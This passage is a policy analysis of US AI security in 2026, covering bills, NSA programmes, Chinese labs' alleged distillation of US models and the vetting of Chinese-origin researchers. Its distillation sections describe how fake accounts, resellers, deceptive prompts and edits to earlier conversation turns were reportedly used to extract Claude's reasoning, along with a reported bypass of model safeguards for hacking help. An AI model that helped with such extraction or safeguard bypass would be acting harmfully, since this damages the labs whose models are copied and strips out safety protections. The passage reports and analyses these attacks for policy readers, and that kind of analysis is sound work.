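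The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* gives no reason for the cuts. The simplest explanation is that the Senate's bill had no playbook, so a short instruction was easier to agree on than a study of government-built AI.

### Proposals for 2027 and the White House's approach

The Senate Intelligence Committee later proposed sharing intelligence with AI developers instead of writing advice for them. Section 701 of its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would set up a three-year NSA pilot to warn developers about hacking, theft, sabotage and attempts to copy their models. This is probably more useful to a lab than general guidance, because a company can act on a specific warning, such as the name of a compromised supplier.

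The pilot is open only to developers that supply the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department, so a lab that refused such work would get no warnings. The NSA could favour companies that have staff with security clearances or are willing to get more. It could not use the pilot to set standards for AI, or exclude a company for its political views.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes two related measures. The NSA would open a test-bed to outside researchers, and the director of national intelligence would assess the risks of AI exports before the Commerce Department licensed them. None of the bill's 11 AI sections revives the study of a government-run project. ExecutiveGov reported that the House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill in July 2026, with more money for AI and changes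 to counterintelligence. The Senate's defence bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, had no intelligence division when it left committee, though negotiators could still add one, as they did for 2026.

A separate AI Security and Innovation Act passed the House Science Committee 29 to 0 in June 2026. It is meant to improve how government and industry identify and reduce AI risks. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, endorsed it, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*.

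President Trump's main measure is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. It directed the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, made companies' participation voluntary, and ruled out compulsory licensing (Mills 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). By August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models under the programme but would not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

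The Commerce Department could already restrict AI models without a licensing law. Ten days after the order, it told Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, following a report that users could bypass the models' safeguards and get unrestricted hacking help. According to Mills, the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

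### What the supporters want

The original bill was easy for both parties to support because it cost companies nothing and did not mention China. The bill to revive the China Initiative, which would direct prosecutors at one country, has only Republican sponsors. Better security measures protect against thieves from any country, so Democrats who distrust the China Initiative's prosecutions can vote for them.

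The sponsors spoke mostly about China. LaHood said the Chinese Communist Party was "aggressively targeting" American AI, and Moolenaar said that "the U.S. must win the AI race". Krishnamoorthi gave similar reasons. In a background note, Gottheimer's office accused DeepSeek of stealing insights from American models through "illegal distillation", though distillation may not be illegal. Kelly focused on how much else depends on AI. "If it's vulnerable, we're vulnerable," he said in his office's announcement, *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*.

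AI safety groups also worry about China, but they would be alarmed by anyone stealing a model, because the thief could remove its safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, endorsed the House bill. Its president, Brad Carson, called the bill "the first step toward hardening lab security" (MacKenzie, *New Bill Would Create "AI Security Playbook"*). The group cited research by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that cheap sabotage could disable leading labs for months. The House bill focuses on theft, so the Senate bill and the final law address sabotage better.

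AI companies want help against attackers they cannot match alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for more government support three months before the bill appeared. On 8 December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were targeting the labs' "models, research, and people", according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). The agency gave no examples, but it is better placed than any company to know about such targeting. Gottheimer's announcement lists no endorsement by a frontier lab, so the companies' support for this bill is inferred from their general requests for help.

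These groups disagree about what should follow the first step. Gottheimer himself moved beyond guidance in September 2026, when he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would make developers give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, so the agency could test whether the models would help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The next month Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking for federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, proposing published hazard levels like those for nuclear sites and independent examiners working inside the companies.

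Supporters of binding rules have a good argument, because a lab that spends heavily on security loses ground to one that does not, and voluntary advice does not change that. Companies and the White House can answer that technology changes faster than regulation and that a bad rule would slow every American lab at once. Such a delay is a serious problem for people whose main aim is to beat China, but safety groups may accept or even welcome some of it.

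The act's supporters disagree more sharply about state control. Companies can welcome warnings from the NSA without wanting to move their best models into a government facility, where they would lose control of their product and perhaps of many of their staff. Someone who believes that only a state can stop another state's spies may accept that loss. The study in the House bill would have given both sides details to debate, including the costs that advocates of a government project seldom have to specify.

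They also disagree about secrecy. Any list of a lab's weaknesses would help a spy, so much of the NSA's work has to be classified. But secret security work can turn into secret regulation. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked labs to pause research that might break encryption, partly for fear that China would steal it. It also reports that the government had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei does not name his sources, and the NSA denies slowing AI down. If he is right, labs already face binding decisions under an officially voluntary system, and outsiders cannot check whether those decisions are sensible.

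### The vetting clause and civil liberties

No civil-liberties group appears to have publicly criticised the House bill's vetting clause, and the sponsors do not appear to have defended it. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* mentions a 2024 lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union against the NSA, but that suit sought records about the agency's own use of AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accepted in September 2026 that lawmakers were "rightly concerned" about security breaches at AI labs. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) urged lawmakers to base any rules on established good practice.

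The silence is understandable because the clause called only for a description of how vetting might work in a project that did not exist, and Congress dropped the clause within six months. The campaign against reviving the China Initiative was also at its height that September.

One could still object that the House bill had no counterpart to the 2022 research-security law's safeguard against ethnic targeting. The Senate version dropped clearances but would have affected ordinary employees more directly. Its guidance would have included "personnel vetting processes" for existing AI developers, whereas the House bill had included vetting in a hypothetical government project. A lab following the Senate guidance could check everyone for debts, undisclosed jobs and unusual downloads, or it could concentrate on staff with relatives in China. The bill did not specify which, though its sponsors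 could easily have added a sentence requiring equal treatment.

The idea of clearances returned a year later as a possible NSA rule rather than a bill. According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters report, the NSA was considering requiring US government clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography research with AI, as well as a right to see important code-breaking results first. The NSA's public statement two days after Reuters first reported these plans did not mention clearances. If the agency adopts the rule, most foreign researchers would lose that work, including any who had spent years on it at an American lab.

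## The 2026 accusations that Chinese companies copied US models from outside

In 2026 American AI companies, and then the US government, accused Chinese companies of copying US models from outside. The Chinese companies allegedly used the models as customers do, often through fake accounts, and trained their own models on the answers. Clearances and background checks don't cover this kind of access because they apply to people who work inside a lab.

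### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer writes many prompts covering a skill, such as fixing faulty code. It sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher", saves the answers and usually throws out the poor ones. Then it trains its own model, the "student", to answer in the same way. The teacher can also grade the student's work, and the developer can train the student to score higher.

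In a 2024 paper, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers described training an Alibaba model on answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They selected about 5,000 answers, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples for training. The example comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. So few answers can be useful because the model being trained has already learned language and general knowledge from its earlier training.

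The student acquires some of the teacher's skills, but not its weights, source code or the methods used to build it. According to the Reuters report, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the developer still needs advanced computing power. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student. Anthropic found in its own experiments that copied reasoning can make a student better at hacking or biology even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

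Distillers need no help from inside the lab, because the lab sells access to its model's answers. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to covert copying on an industrial scale. It does not sell access to its model Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Chinese labs buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations". The resellers run thousands of accounts under false identities, and some pay with stolen cards or use access keys stolen from real customers.

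### What the labs disclosed

OpenAI had complained about the practice since early 2025. In February 2026 it told the House select committee on China that it had evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models, as Defense One (2026) reported. Google disclosed an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic gave the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, it accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

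Anthropic said it had identified the labs from internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is good circumstantial evidence, and Anthropic said industry partners had seen some of the same activity. But Anthropic has not published the underlying logs, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it supports export controls on chips and argues that Chinese progress would look less impressive if people knew how much of it was copied.

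Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave far larger numbers. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' questions to Claude, passing off Claude's answers as their own and keeping some for training. If they did, they exposed Chinese secrets to an American company. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thought was probably linked to China's army, had uploaded surveillance data about a person in Chengdu.

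### The government's accusations

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memo named no company. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios promised to tell US companies who was attempting this and how, to help them coordinate their defences, and to "explore" ways of holding the culprits accountable. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

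On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) went further in a joint advisory. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

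The agencies can draw on intelligence that the labs lack, so their support makes the basic allegation more credible. Some of their details are doubtful, however. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either American model came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but DeepSeek could not have used those two models to make the original R1. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away.

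The claim that the Chinese government knew about a campaign does not mean that the government ordered it. In the documents that Reuters reviewed, the government encourages distillation in general but does not tell companies to distil American models.

### China's replies and the dispute over its progress

The three labs that Anthropic accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI also did not immediately respond to questions about the September advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry did respond, urging Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributing China's progress to self-reliance. Commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the US campaign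 as an extension of an older American story about stolen intellectual property and predicted that export controls and sanctions would follow.

Chinese officials had been less dismissive in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

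The two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In written testimony to the House China committee in April, Chan called the campaigns serious but said that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the Chinese labs' published work.

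The number of exchanges measures how much a lab collected but can't establish how much its model improved as a result. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had taken, which shows that distillation could have mattered a great deal. A direct test would compare the same Chinese model trained with and without the copied answers, and only its developer could easily run one.

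A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's latest model can build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale and says it has seen no attempt to distil it, so Zhipu probably did not copy the skill directly from that model. Zhipu may have developed the skill independently or built on reasoning copied from weaker American models, and the public evidence does not show which contributed more.

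Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. That is plausible for a lab that only distils, but a cheap model just behind the leaders can still take their customers. The House committees found that American companies are adopting Chinese models because they are inexpensive and easy to customise. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models too. But those models are openly released, so using them under their licences is not comparable to using fake accounts.

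### Is it illegal?

Distillation as a technique is "not illegal", as Reuters says, but the campaigns alleged in 2026 also involved other acts, some of which may be crimes.

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to make. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids this use without permission. But breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. A lab that sued would also have to show that the terms bound the Chinese company, and not just a reseller with an invented name. Even if the lab won, it might struggle to collect damages in China.

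Trade-secret theft is harder to establish. An answer that a lab has sold to a customer is hardly secret, and the law permits reverse engineering. Prosecutors could reply that opening an account under a false name is misrepresentation, which the law treats as an improper way to obtain a secret. Their best example would be Claude's raw reasoning, which Anthropic withholds from customers and which several of the Chinese labs allegedly extracted with deceptive prompts. The agencies' belief that Beijing probably knew about the copying would not be enough to prove economic espionage.

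The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer system without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people allowed to use a system do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose, which makes it difficult to prosecute violations of terms of service. Using a stolen access key or paying with a stolen card is much more clearly a crime. But the thief may be a reseller, and prosecutors would have to prove that the lab buying the access was involved. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that existing computer-misuse and trade-secret laws are probably not enough.

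### Bills, but no penalties yet

No prosecution over these campaigns had become public by early December 2026. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. The Commerce Department restricts exports to companies on this list. Zhipu was already on it, yet Anthropic says the company copied Claude's reasoning in June 2026, so a listing alone may do little to deter copying.

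The main proposal is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Michigan Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the House on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and the networks that supply fake accounts. The government would publish their names and decide whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their property, and Just Security argues that this discretion would give him something to bargain with. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

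The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill's purpose but objects that its definition of copying relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. A company could then change who is exposed to federal sanctions by rewriting its own terms. The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) has a similar weakness. It calls training that complies with the model owner's terms a legitimate research method, distinct from a "model extraction attack", so the owner's terms still strongly affect what counts as an attack. Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on defences.

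IAPS, a think tank, also suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, but that law requires a significant theft of trade secrets, so the same legal doubts would arise. Just Security warns that sanctions would require American cloud companies to screen more customers, and that freezing the labs' property would create legal problems for US firms whose products use the labs' models.

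### Which defences help

Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive, but resellers can use stolen identities. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers often exploited them. This will make it harder for students and small companies, who may have the least paperwork to offer, to get access.

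Monitoring usage works best against heavy users. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from some 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account, far more than a person typing questions would send. Moonshot's forwarding of customers' questions would be much harder to spot, because it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, fewer than six per account per day. A limit low enough to stop that would make the product useless to other users, so a lab has to look for patterns across many accounts.

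Even a good detector can flag more legitimate customers than distillers. Suppose that 5,000 of a lab's million accounts belong to distillers, and that its software flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag 4,750 distillers and 9,950 legitimate customers. The agencies recommend, among other things, that labs "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. In this example, two-thirds of the people who received altered answers would be legitimate customers, and they would not know that anything was wrong. Asking flagged customers to verify their identity would do the legitimate ones less harm.

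Labs can also hide their models' raw reasoning. This deprives distillers of some of the most useful training material, but it also makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached an answer. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation because distillers had used such changes to extract reasoning. The restriction also prevents developers from editing a conversation for ordinary reasons, such as removing a mistake.

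Sharing warnings inconveniences customers much less. Several networks of fake accounts served more than one Chinese lab, so when one company detects a fake account, warning the others may help them find the rest of the network. But Just Security reported that US labs were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed competitors to tell each other. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014.

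Vetting employees does not prevent this copying, because a reseller's customers can copy a model without help from anyone at the lab, and none of these disclosures includes an accusation that an employee helped. Guarding the weights does not prevent it either, because the copying uses the answers that the model gives to customers. The surest defence is to choose those customers carefully, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a lab that did this with every model would give up most of its business.

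## Researchers of Chinese origin inside US AI companies

An AI company can vet its employees much more thoroughly than it can customers who conceal their identity by buying through resellers. But many researchers at American AI companies and universities studied in China, so a rule that treats people who studied there as a special risk would affect much of the workforce that builds the models.

### How many there are, and how many stay

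The best-known counts are based on researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about one paper in five. The Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China, took a random sample of 175 papers from the 2019 conference and looked up the education and employers of their 675 authors. It repeated the study for 2022. It used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin.

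Most of the results come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The 38% in the table comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Authors at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
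| Authors at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| US-based authors with a first degree from China | 27% | 38% |
| Chinese-educated authors who were at US institutions | 56% | About a third |

Between 2019 and 2022, American AI research came to depend more heavily on people from China. Chinese-educated researchers rose from 27% to 38% of authors at US institutions, but they stayed at about 16% of all authors because the US institutions' share of the total fell from 59% to 42%. Over the same period, Chinese-educated authors everywhere grew from 29% of the total to nearly half. Most of them were at US institutions in 2019, but by 2022 only about a third were (an estimate from the other figures), and the rest were mainly in China.

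Most researchers of Chinese origin already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had earned their first degree in China and were at US institutions at the time. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of those at companies worked for one of seven very large ones, including Google, Meta and Nvidia.

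With only 100 people in the sample, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 79% to 92%. The study also classified institutions by headquarters, so it would count someone at an American company's laboratory in Beijing as having stayed in the United States. And a first degree is an imperfect sign of origin, because it leaves out people who were born in China but went to university in America. Even so, the result is close to an older one. *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, summarises research that found that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in AI stayed for at least five years.

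A few departures can still matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, one of the companies that US agencies later accused of distilling American models. Another of the ten also founded a start-up, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

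The supply of new researchers looks less secure. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that migration of AI talent to the United States, from all countries, has fallen by 89% since 2017. This is compatible with a high stay rate, which covers only people who have already arrived. An American lab could keep nearly all its Chinese researchers and still find it increasingly hard to replace those who leave.

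### Tighter screening since 2024

In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and other companies were checking employees and job applicants more closely because they feared that foreign governments would use compromised staff to access their secrets. The venture capital firm Sequoia had urged some of the companies it backs to do the same, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. Design & Reuse, a trade site, says the industry began paying more attention to insiders in 2023, so the trend started before Linwei Ding's arrest in March 2024.

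It is less clear whether companies apply the new checks equally. Voice of America's *Silicon Valley steps up screening on Chinese employees to counter espionage* specifies Chinese employees in its headline but refers to employees and applicants in general in its opening. The headline could fit companies that check everyone or companies that check only people from China.

In April 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of them can access model weights, and which roles it considers too sensitive for them to hold (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports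 that the senators were concerned about insiders' access as well as hacking.

The senators' first example was Ding. They wrote that the Justice Department had "found" that Chinese national policies motivated him. That was the prosecution's argument, and the judge threw out the espionage convictions four months later.

The New York Times reported on 2 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had issued staff guidance ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises the report, describes a woman approaching a Google AI engineer at a New York gym. She said she was from a small town near where he grew up. He reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was probably a spy. A member of that team estimated that suspected "honey traps", in which a spy uses romance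 to recruit or compromise someone, had nearly doubled in a year.

Some companies had discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. Like a rule based on nationality, this would hold back many people who had done nothing wrong because a spy might target one of them. It would probably also be unlawful sex discrimination.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies, which can include help with vetting staff, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. But the Times found that the administration had disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort by the Justice and Commerce Departments against technology theft. Former officials told a House committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's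 efforts, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Companies that get less help from law enforcement have more reason to decide for themselves whom to trust.

### Visas for Chinese students

Most of the researchers in the Carnegie sample earned their first degree in China and came to the United States later, often as doctoral students, so visa policy affects whom AI companies can hire several years later. On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Chinese Communist Party or in "critical fields". He also promised closer scrutiny of future applicants from China and Hong Kong. China replied that the United States should "immediately correct its mistakes", according to Axios' *U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese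 students* (2025).

Rubio did not define "critical fields". Michigan Public (2025) noted that, depending on the definition, the policy could affect many of the roughly 280,000 Chinese students then in the country. The meaning of party "connections" was also unclear, since the party has about 100 million members and runs committees in Chinese universities. A machine learning student whose mother belonged to the party could not tell from the announcement whether she was at risk.

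The government does not seem to have revoked visas on the scale the announcement suggested. By August it had reportedly revoked about 6,000 student visas, but these belonged to students of various nationalities, according to the Migration Policy Institute. Donald Trump then promised visas to 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number enrolled.

The United States nevertheless issued over a third fewer student visas to Chinese applicants in the summer of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *US student visas for Chinese and Indian nationals plummet under Trump* (2026). *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025* (Alexander, 2026) reports a 28% fall for 2025 as a whole. Visas for Indian students fell by about 57% over the same period, although Rubio's announcement had not mentioned them. General immigration restrictions therefore probably explain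 much of the decline in visas for Chinese students too.

The latest enrolment figures are poor evidence of the announcement's effect because they cover the academic year that was ending when Rubio spoke. Almost 266,000 Chinese students were enrolled in 2024–25, down from more than 277,000 the year before, according to Higher Ed Dive. Times Higher Education's *Visa concerns blamed as overseas student numbers fall by fifth in US* reports that this was the fifth fall in a row and left the total 29% below its 2019–20 peak. The pandemic and better opportunities in China had been reducing the numbers for years. In the Migration Policy Institute's survey, at least 60% of Chinese students said they had faced discrimination in the United States, and many who wanted to go home cited this as one reason.

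### China's limits on its own experts

In 2025 Chinese officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States, but did not formally ban them from going. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, the officials worried that the travellers might reveal China's progress in AI, or that Washington might detain them and use them in negotiations.

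The restrictions became stricter in May 2026. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long placed such controls on researchers in sensitive fields and executives of state-owned companies. New foreign investment rules, in force since 1 July, also restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

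These controls make it harder for American labs to recruit from Chinese companies, but they may also help the labs keep their current researchers. A researcher in California who takes a job at Alibaba could lose the freedom to attend a conference in Vancouver or visit a child at school in Boston. No one has yet measured whether this prospect affects researchers' decisions.

### Yao Shunyu's move to Google DeepMind

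Yao Shunyu, a physicist, left a research post at Berkeley and joined Anthropic on 1 October 2024, as work began on the model that became Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He resigned on 19 September 2025 and joined Google DeepMind ten days later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), Yao attributed about 40% of his decision to leave to what he called Anthropic's "anti-china statements". He particularly objected to a recent announcement that described China as an "adversarial nation", and wrote that he saw no way to stay.

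He said the remaining 60% was more complicated and mostly involved internal information he could not disclose. He also did not want a single lab to shape everything he knew about AI. He still recommended Anthropic to physicists who wanted to enter the field. He believed most of its staff would disagree with the phrase.

Yao did not name the announcement, but two weeks before he resigned Anthropic had said it would stop selling its services to companies with majority Chinese ownership. An Anthropic executive put the cost of the policy, which applied to customers and not employees, in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

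In early 2025, several months before Yao's departure raised the same question, ChinaTalk's host asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, what he would tell Chinese nationals studying in the West who wondered why they should work for him. Amodei answered that "this isn't about Chinese people versus American people". He said he was worried about how authoritarian governments would use the technology, and that he welcomed talented researchers from everywhere. His first hope for DeepSeek's engineers was that they would come to work in the United States, for Anthropic or another company.

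Anthropic does not appear to have answered Yao directly, but it kept the policy. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, published on 21 October, Amodei (2025) wrote that the company had given up significant revenue to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party's military and intelligence services. He presented Anthropic as the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies.

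Amodei's distinction between a government and its people is real, and a company can refuse to supply an army without distrusting its own staff. But the phrase that offended Yao named the nation rather than its government. It resembles "foreign adversary", the label US trade regulations apply to China, and an official label can sound very different to an employee with family there.

Yao's resignation shows that a lab can lose someone over its public position on China without screening or accusing anyone. By his own estimate, though, such statements were the smaller part of his reasons, and one case cannot show how Chinese researchers in general feel about them. He went to another US lab, so the country kept his skills. Yao also wrote that core AI research no longer produces papers. This points to a weakness in studies that trace researchers through conference papers, which will miss some of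 the people the labs would least like to lose.

### What an employer may lawfully do

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. It covers hiring, assignments, promotion and pay, and it protects people on temporary visas. A separate immigration statute, 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, forbids employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on work visas.

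Title VII gives a Chinese national on a work visa only partial protection. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the law does not by itself stop a company from preferring citizens to non-citizens. It added that a citizenship rule is unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A lab that closed a post to everyone on a visa would therefore have a stronger defense than one that accepted Canadians and Indians but refused Chinese applicants.

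Both laws make exceptions when the government requires the restriction, such as for work that needs a security clearance. A company's own belief that Chinese employees are riskier does not qualify.

Export law can restrict what foreign employees see. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an employer that shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Letting an engineer read a design or explaining it aloud can count as sharing. If the technology needs a licence for China, the employer must get one before sharing it with a Chinese engineer on a work visa. The rule does not cover US permanent residents such as Ding, so it would not have stopped Google from showing him chip designs.

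A company cannot issue a security clearance, because the government decides who may see classified information. A US citizen born in China can hold a clearance, but courts rarely review the merits of a refusal.

| | US citizen born in China | Chinese national with permanent residence | Chinese national on a work visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against national-origin discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
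| Protection against citizenship discrimination in hiring | Yes | Yes, but it can lapse if the person delays applying for citizenship | No |
| Employer needs a licence to share technology controlled for China | No | No | Yes |
| Can normally hold a security clearance | Yes | No | No |

Grassley and Banks did not distinguish between these groups when they asked which roles companies closed to Chinese nationals. A company that closes roles to them would need to show that export rules or a government contract required each exclusion. Otherwise, its answer to the senators could become evidence in a discrimination suit.

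The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models shows how suddenly the legal position can change. It covered "any foreign national", including Anthropic's own staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the department probably relied on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about selling chips to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad. The order is not public, so it is unclear whether it exempted permanent residents, as the ordinary rule does.

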